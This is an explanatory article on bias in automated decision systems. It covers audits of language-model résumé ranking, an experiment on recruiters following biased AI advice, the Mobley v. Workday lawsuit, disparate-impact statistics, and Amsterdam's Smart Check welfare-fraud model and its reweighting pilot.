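After seeing recruiters say online that they used ChatGPT to rank candidates, graduate student Kate Glazko and colleagues found that it ranked résumés lower when they implied a disability (University of Washington, 2024). Written instructions not to be ableist reduced the bias for all but one of the disabilities tested. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and the effect of such instructions may be as fragile as that of the anti-bias prompts for race.

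Race can also show in how someone writes. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research by Valentin Hofmann and others in which models responded more favorably when someone's group was stated explicitly than when it was indicated indirectly. They caution that their own results, which are based on names, may not apply to dialect. None of the name audits varied the applicant's age, although older workers are among those suing the screening company Workday.

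### People who follow biased advice

Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. Their experiment tested how much human review protects applicants when the software's recommendations are biased.

The 528 participants, recruited online, chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equivalent qualifications. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which participants were not paying attention. A participant who rejected the fifth candidate had to favour one racial group. Participants did one round without advice and three with it, and 1,526 rounds were usable. The researchers based the "moderate"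 bias on the behaviour of real embedding models. The table gives the results for the better-paid jobs.

| Advice from the AI | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
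| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people reproduced it almost exactly. Kyra Wilson told HR Dive that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious", but when the AI recommended only one racial group, participants resisted a little and most still followed its advice.

The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters would follow such advice. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants could save effort by following the AI without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter who sees a clearly better candidate has a reason to overrule the software. But real recruiters are often just as short of time as the participants were, and participants' previous hiring experience had no detectable effect on their choices.

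Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit association test might reduce the effect. Some participants first took this timed sorting task, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. The article reports that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but the result is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing Asian candidates less often for low-paid jobs.

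Among participants who said the recommendations were not important to them, advice changed choices by 4 percentage points on average when it strongly favoured the group stereotypically associated with a job, and by 49 points when it strongly favoured the other group.

### Compared with human recruiters

The participants showed no racial preference when they worked alone, but they knew they were in a study. Economists have tested real employers without telling them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found in 2004 that résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Gao and colleagues report that applications with white names still had an advantage of 1.6 percentage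 points.

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than this. But the harm a gap does also depends on how many people get callbacks. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, Black applicants had a callback rate of about 6.5%, roughly 3.2 points below that of white applicants, so they had to send about 15 applications to expect one callback, while white applicants had to send about 10. If a model approved 56% of applicants, as the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test did, the same gap would barely change the number of applications someone had to send.

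Current evidence suggests that some language models discriminate less against Black applicants than human recruiters have, at least when names are the only signal of race. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which screening with a simple language model reduced the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. An employer deciding whether to automate should compare the software with its own recruiters, because the effect on applicants depends on how biased each is and whether the software replaces the recruiters or advises them.

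When many employers use the same model, they can all reject the same people. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 70% of applicants at the first sift. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject that person is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all use one model that gives the résumé the same result every time, the chance is 70%. Applicants average seven rejections in both cases, but with the shared model each applicant gets either ten or none. A quirk that the model marks down can therefore keep someone out of a whole line of work, rather than the one job they might lose if a single recruiter disliked it.

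Real cases will fall in between, because employers advertise different jobs and write different prompts. Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI somewhere in hiring, but the estimate doesn't measure how many share a model. No employer could detect the problem from its own records, because its rejection rate would look the same either way. Someone would have to track the same applicants across employers.

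## Job applicants in court: Mobley v. Workday

A company that supplies screening software to thousands of employers is better placed to spot bias than any single applicant or employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, is testing whether applicants can hold such a company responsible if its tools disadvantage some groups. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. Nearly four years after the case began, the parties are still arguing over who can sue together and what the available data can prove.

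### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

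Mobley sued in February 2023. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 for lack of detail but allowed him to file a new one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims in the new complaint go ahead. These were claims of disparate impact, which challenge a practice because of its effects. She dismissed his claim of deliberate discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowing about an unequal effect is not the same in law as intending it.

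Lin compared the 100 rejections to 100 qualified people like Mobley all failing to get work at one employer, a comparison that is generous to Mobley. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But someone with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of failing all 100 times. Mobley's applications also described the same person, so one weakness in his record could explain many of the rejections.

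His account was enough to start a case because a complaint only has to be plausible. Winning requires a comparison with other applicants.

### When a software company counts as an employer

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as deciding which applicants to reject.

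Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer made the decision itself. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, take part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin dismissed his separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

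At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Its customers would not know, so nobody could accuse them of intentional discrimination. It seemed no one would be liable unless the law treated the vendor as an agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had also argued in April 2024 that Workday could be liable, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes.

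The ruling took Mobley's allegations as true, so he still has to prove that employers delegated anything. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says customers choose which features to switch on, configure them and decide whom to reject. This could well be true of some customers and not others, since one recruiter may ignore the scores while another may never open an application with a low one.

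A June 2026 ruling gave the applicants a second legal basis for their claims. California's employment law makes a vendor directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not its customers are also liable. Lin held that the applicants could use that law because they allege that Workday runs its screening tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). HR Dive reported that Workday did not dispute that it designed, trained and operated the tools there. Other companies based in California could therefore face such claims from applicants who live in other states.

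### What the applicants have to prove

The disparate impact claim dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers much more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent to discriminate.

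An applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have served the business equally well.

Those are the rules for race and sex under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers can defend age cases more easily, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age and do not have to adopt a less harmful alternative.

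Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring age claims of this kind. Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The applicants could therefore prove that the tools disadvantage older people and still lose the age claim on appeal.

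### One practice or several

The applicants say the practice they are challenging is Workday's AI recommendation system. Workday says there is no single system, because the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch searches past applicants for people to fill new openings. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024.

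In July 2025, Lin allowed people screened by HiredScore's features to join the age claim, Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported. She left Workday's objection for later. The objection is strong, because evidence that Candidate Skills Match disadvantages older people would not show that Spotlight does. But it supports judging each feature separately more than it supports making every applicant sue alone, because everyone whom Candidate Skills Match scored at a given employer has the same question about how it works.

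### Measuring the gap

In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rough test of whether a selection method has an unequal effect. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. Suppose an employer's software advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 105 of 500 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7, which is below the threshold. With this many applicants, a gap of nine percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

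The test is unreliable for small groups. If five of ten white applicants advance and three of ten Black applicants do, the ratio is only 0.6, but such a difference often arises by chance. The test can also miss large gaps in rejection rates and flag small gaps in selection rates. Selection rates of 90% and 75% pass with a ratio of 0.83, although the second group is rejected two and a half times as often. Rates of 4% and 3% fail with a ratio of 0.75, although they differ by one percentage point. Courts therefore also look at whether a gap is statistically significant, and neither passing nor failing the four-fifths test settles a case. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnicity, not age, though anyone can calculate the same ratio for older applicants.

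A larger difficulty in Mobley's case is that the applicants applied to hundreds of employers. Combining their results can create a gap that no employer has. In this invented example, two employers each treat both age groups exactly alike:

| | Under 40, advanced | 40 and over, advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
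| Both employers | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The combined ratio is 0.43 only because most older people applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. This supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine hiring job by job.

Lin rejected a similar argument in 2025, when she allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group. She wrote that a company-wide policy can have a discriminatory effect overall even if some branches show none. Both points can be right. A statistician can compare applicants for the same job and then combine those comparisons. In the example above, this method would correctly find no gap. It requires knowing which job each person applied for, their age, and how the software scored them.

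### Data that neither side has produced

Applicants generally cannot tell whether an employer used a particular Workday feature. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let people aged 40 and over join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend them. They must also show that the employer received that result or that the software rejected them automatically.

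Applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified for the job or would have got it. The harm in such a claim is losing the chance to compete on equal terms. Applicants who want compensation may have to prove more.

Workday warned that invitations to join could reach hundreds of millions of applicants, but just over 15,000 people joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) observed that the standard for this first stage was low. Workday has now asked Lin to break up the group, saying there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

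The applicants do not have the missing evidence. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Judge Lin thought at the time that Workday could probably provide the necessary data, because its contracts let it disclose customers' data under a court order. She suggested estimating applicants' ages from their graduation years.

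A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. She ruled that Workday did not control the data because its contracts gave it no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the employers the applicants' lawyers had approached said the lawyers should ask Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

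Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tested for bias, but Beeler decided that this did not waive the privilege. One argument for such secrecy is that companies might test less if their opponents could use every bad result against them. But secrecy also lets a company tell customers that it tests its tools while keeping the results from the people the tools may have harmed.

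The applicants won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. These reports will be of limited use for the age claim, since the standard federal workforce report counts employees by race, sex and type of job, not by age, and leaves out rejected applicants.

In November 2026 Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data the applicants obtained in the case contains no ages. This gap is serious because the largest organised group in the case is suing over age. The applicants' lawyers may be partly to blame. Lin said in January that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". But even a diligent lawyer would have struggled to get records that Workday does not legally control and its customers do not want to provide.

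### Did the software cause the rejections?

Even a measured gap would not show that Workday's software caused it. Recruiters may have preferred younger people, or the employer may have set a requirement that fewer older people met. If Workday's software only applied that requirement, it would be like the spreadsheet in Lin's example. An overnight rejection suggests that the decision was automated, but it doesn't show whether the software was applying Workday's rule or the employer's.

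Workday says the applicants' own statements count against them, because they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible, but the statements are weak evidence for either side. Most applications fail at any employer, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection have probably been rejected many times. Their experiences would look much the same even if a feature had raised older applicants' rejection rate from 93% to 96%.

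A better test would compare each employer's results before and after it switched a feature on. Suppose an employer interviewed 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones before the switch, and 20% and 13% after it, so the gap grew from two percentage points to seven. If the jobs, applicants and recruiters stayed much the same, the software would be the most likely cause. According to Workday, the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

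In 2024 Lin accepted research on biased algorithms, including Amazon's abandoned résumé ranker, as support for Mobley's claim that Workday's tools caused his rejections. That was reasonable for deciding whether the claim was plausible. But audits of other companies' software cannot show what Workday's tools did, because they have found biases in both directions.

### Is the score about the job?

Workday says its tools assess people's qualifications and are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". But Mobley's résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, and software could infer his race from the college and his approximate age from the year.

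Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma who joined Mobley's suit, says hiring software can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Judge Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 because it contained no facts about how Workday's products would disadvantage someone with a physical disability, but let an expanded version proceed in June. Hughes still has to show that Workday's tools use these signs.

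Whether a match score is job-related depends partly on what the software learned to predict. The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI to recognise desirable candidates using information about employers' existing staff, which would tend to favour people who resemble those already hired. Workday disputes this. If a score measures only how well someone's skills match an advert, Workday has a better defence, though it may still need evidence that people with higher scores do better work. It could be hard to justify one score for thousands of different jobs.

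To show that a less harmful alternative exists, the applicants would need a test like the one Obermeyer's team ran on the hospital risk score, which compared different labels. A similar test here might remove graduation years or career gaps and check whether employers still found equally good candidates. Workday and its customers could run this test much more easily than the applicants could.

Lin may not decide any of this at the next hearing, on 9 March 2027. She is due to consider Workday's request to break up the age group and the applicants' September 2026 request to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. People have to sign up to join the age group, but a class generally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of applicants. If Lin rules against the applicants on both requests, each could still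 sue alone, but few would find it worth paying for the experts and data they would need.

### The federal government steps back

In his April 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC had backed Mobley a year earlier, but by the time of the order it had taken down its guidance on AI in hiring. In September 2025 the agency told staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

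The order did not end cases like Mobley's. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a president cannot remove it, and people can sue under it themselves. Job applicants are therefore better protected than patients, because the disparate-impact rules that HHS abandoned in July 2026 were the department's own regulations.

Applicants have still lost the EEOC's help. The agency can demand records from employers when it investigates a complaint, without first persuading a judge to let thousands of people sue together, so it might have obtained the applicant data that Mobley's lawyers have not.

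### State and city rules

Several states have kept or extended their own protections. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which could help future applicants whose claims depend on old scores. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics.

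*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law does less to address Workday's argument that the employers are responsible.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios for race and sex, as in the four-fifths test, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require testing for age or disability bias, so the required audits would not have supplied the evidence missing from Mobley's age claim.

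Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. So an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one.

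The city could impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it has done little to find violations. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. For a December 2025 audit, the New York state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. The law has produced some public statistics on bias, but there is little sign that it has changed how most employers use these tools.

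### A claim that needs no comparison

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, another California lawsuit, filed in January 2026, job applicants accuse Eightfold AI of gathering personal information about them from unverified outside sources and ranking them on their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. They are suing under laws on credit reports and background checks, so they do not have to prove a disparity.

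The main federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, gives people the right to know when an employer obtains such a report on them, to see a copy before the employer rejects them because of it, and to dispute mistakes. The applicants have to persuade the court that an AI-built ranking is the kind of report the law covers, but they do not have to show that Eightfold's rankings disadvantaged any group.

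A win would give applicants a right to see their reports, so they would at least know that the software had scored them. Workday says most of the people in Mobley's age group cannot show that it did. A win would not by itself make the rankings fair, because an accurate report can still put older or disabled people at a disadvantage.

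## Welfare claimants: Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Unlike Workday, which has kept its bias tests from the applicants suing it, Amsterdam's city government was open about an algorithm it was building to check welfare applications. When reporters asked about it in 2023, the city immediately gave them the code and documents. The city had worked hard to make the algorithm fair and was confident it had succeeded, but a live trial that year gave it reason to doubt this.

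### The scandals that came before

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The entire government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

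The risk model used parents' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. It is less certain how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty International (2023) holds that the tax authority's discriminatory algorithm helped cause the scandal, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives it a leading role. But in an earlier account, Lighthouse Reports called the extent of its role unclear. That seems fairer, because a risk score can only flag people, and officials made the accusations.

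Rotterdam built its own fraud model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations and scored each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year, and went through some people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes. The "fraud" label the model learned to predict also covered honest mistakes.

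To find out how each input affected the model's scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. It tested the other inputs in a similar way. Being a woman, a parent, young, short of money or poor at Dutch raised a person's score. The reporters could not check whether the women the model flagged had broken the rules less often than the men it flagged, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes.

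Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks found a violation in 10 of every 100 people, the model's checks would find 15. The city had also written code to test for unequal treatment but never ran it. It suspended the model after auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data it used could bias its results. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that discriminatory ideas about claimants were older than the algorithm and shaped the indicators it used.

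### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

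Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first review. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep claimants out of debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

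It chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each feature and adds the effects together:

log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *s* is the risk score, *b* is a starting value, and each *f* is the amount that one feature adds or takes away. Some versions also include effects for pairs of features. A caseworker can see whether an applicant's score is high because of, say, their assets or their past benefits. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, which makes a score much harder to trace.

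Smart Check's 15 features included a person's assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses the city had on file for them. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The system flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer would then check the flag, a colleague would investigate, and an official from another department would make the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register. The city also trained staff to guard against automation bias, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the project, and carried out data protection and human rights assessments.

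### Learning from the caseworkers' choices

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, so it knew what investigators had found in the cases caseworkers sent them, but not how many errors they would have found in the rest. Banks have the same selective labels problem with the people they refuse. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the labels reflected officials' opinions as well as claimants' errors.

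Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that the model could inherit caseworkers' past prejudice against an ethnic group.

Selection can also distort the data in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 100 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers send 160 Dutch applicants to investigators, often on slight doubts, and the investigators find errors in 72 cases. The caseworkers send 80 non-Dutch applicants, on stronger evidence, and the investigators find errors in 48. The caseworkers have put more Dutch applicants through needless investigations (88 against 32). But the error rate among those investigated is 45% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so a model trained on these cases will rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier if its features give some clue to nationality.

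Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam. The city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, while the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often. Nobody can confirm this explanation without knowing how many errors the caseworkers missed. If the city had kept using Smart Check, much of the next training data would have come from the model's own flags, creating a feedback loop like the one in crime forecasting.

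### The first model's mistakes

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later published the following results for the original model, based on counts the city supplied.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
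| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the second row, which it called the false positive share. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be investigated needlessly as people with a Western nationality.

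This measure is practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged, whereas the third row depends on knowing who among the others had done nothing wrong. But equal shares do not always mean equal risks for innocent people. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch person. The difference would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, most of whom have nothing to investigate.

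### Changing the weight of past cases

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It used a technique called reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others and leaves the cases themselves unchanged. A common way to set the weights is to divide the number of cases there would be if group and label were unrelated by the number there really are. In an invented set of 200 cases, half of them investigation-worthy, the weights would be:

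| Training cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |

Training multiplies each case's error by its weight. Without the weights, a model given only each applicant's group would minimize its error by scoring Western applicants 0.4 and the others 0.6. With the weights, it would score both groups 0.5. Inferring nationality from people's addresses or past benefits therefore no longer reduces the model's training error.

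Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern, and in the city's tests the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Among flagged applicants, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch people in how often the flag was wrong also grew, an example of the conflict between fairness measures that COMPAS made famous.

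Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could leave unfairness within a group. In the example above, suppose the non-Western cases are 50 women and 50 men, and 40 of the women but only 20 of the men are investigation-worthy. After reweighting, the investigation-worthy share is 50% for the whole group, but 73% for the women and 31% for the men. The city could add weights for sex as well, but it would then have to consider age, parenthood and every combination of them, each with fewer cases.

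### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, but Lighthouse Reports dates its start to June. The table shows which applicants were more often wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
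|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model's bias had reversed and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. Nobody has fully explained why. The city had set the weights using data on people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and a correction fitted to that group may not work for all applicants, just as X-ray models that were fair at one hospital became unfair at another.

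Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes identically. If the model wrongly flagged more than 10% of the men, the same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias. The city's evaluation called its bias analysis inconclusive, which is reasonable for a pilot this small.

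The number of people the model flagged is easier to explain. About half the cases in its training files warranted investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56, the threshold for flagging, means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of applicants warranted investigation, and they otherwise resembled the people in the files, the odds would fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096. An applicant at the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, instead of 56%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, though that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

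Accounts of the model's performance conflict. The city's research site reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. The Lighthouse account deserves more weight because Lighthouse published the counts and its analysis. But Lighthouse also says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants.

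In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. More data would have helped, but it might not have been enough to answer the question. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical tests match the legal test for discrimination.

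### Going back to the caseworkers

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, points out that stopping was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. A city can test a model on thousands of cases and adjust it, but Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them.

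The comparison with caseworkers is fair, as it is with recruiters in hiring, but the pilot gave little support to Berkers and Chen's argument. Smart Check was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers and, according to the reporters' analysis, was no better at finding errors. A city also doesn't need a fraud model to measure its staff's bias. It can record whom they flag, what investigators find and which groups those people belong to, then change its training or its rules. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

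The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalls discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. The council did not learn of Smart Check until March 2023, after the team had been working on it for years.

### The claimants who said no

In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected to treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud and to the city's use of algorithms without democratic control. It also called the use of so much personal data disproportionate, when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

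The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the project, and participation did change the design. But the council had advised against building the system at all, and it had no power over that decision. De Koning doubted that its members would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefits system. That may be true, but it does not make their argument about proportion wrong, because a perfectly unbiased model would still process everyone's data to find a small number of errors.

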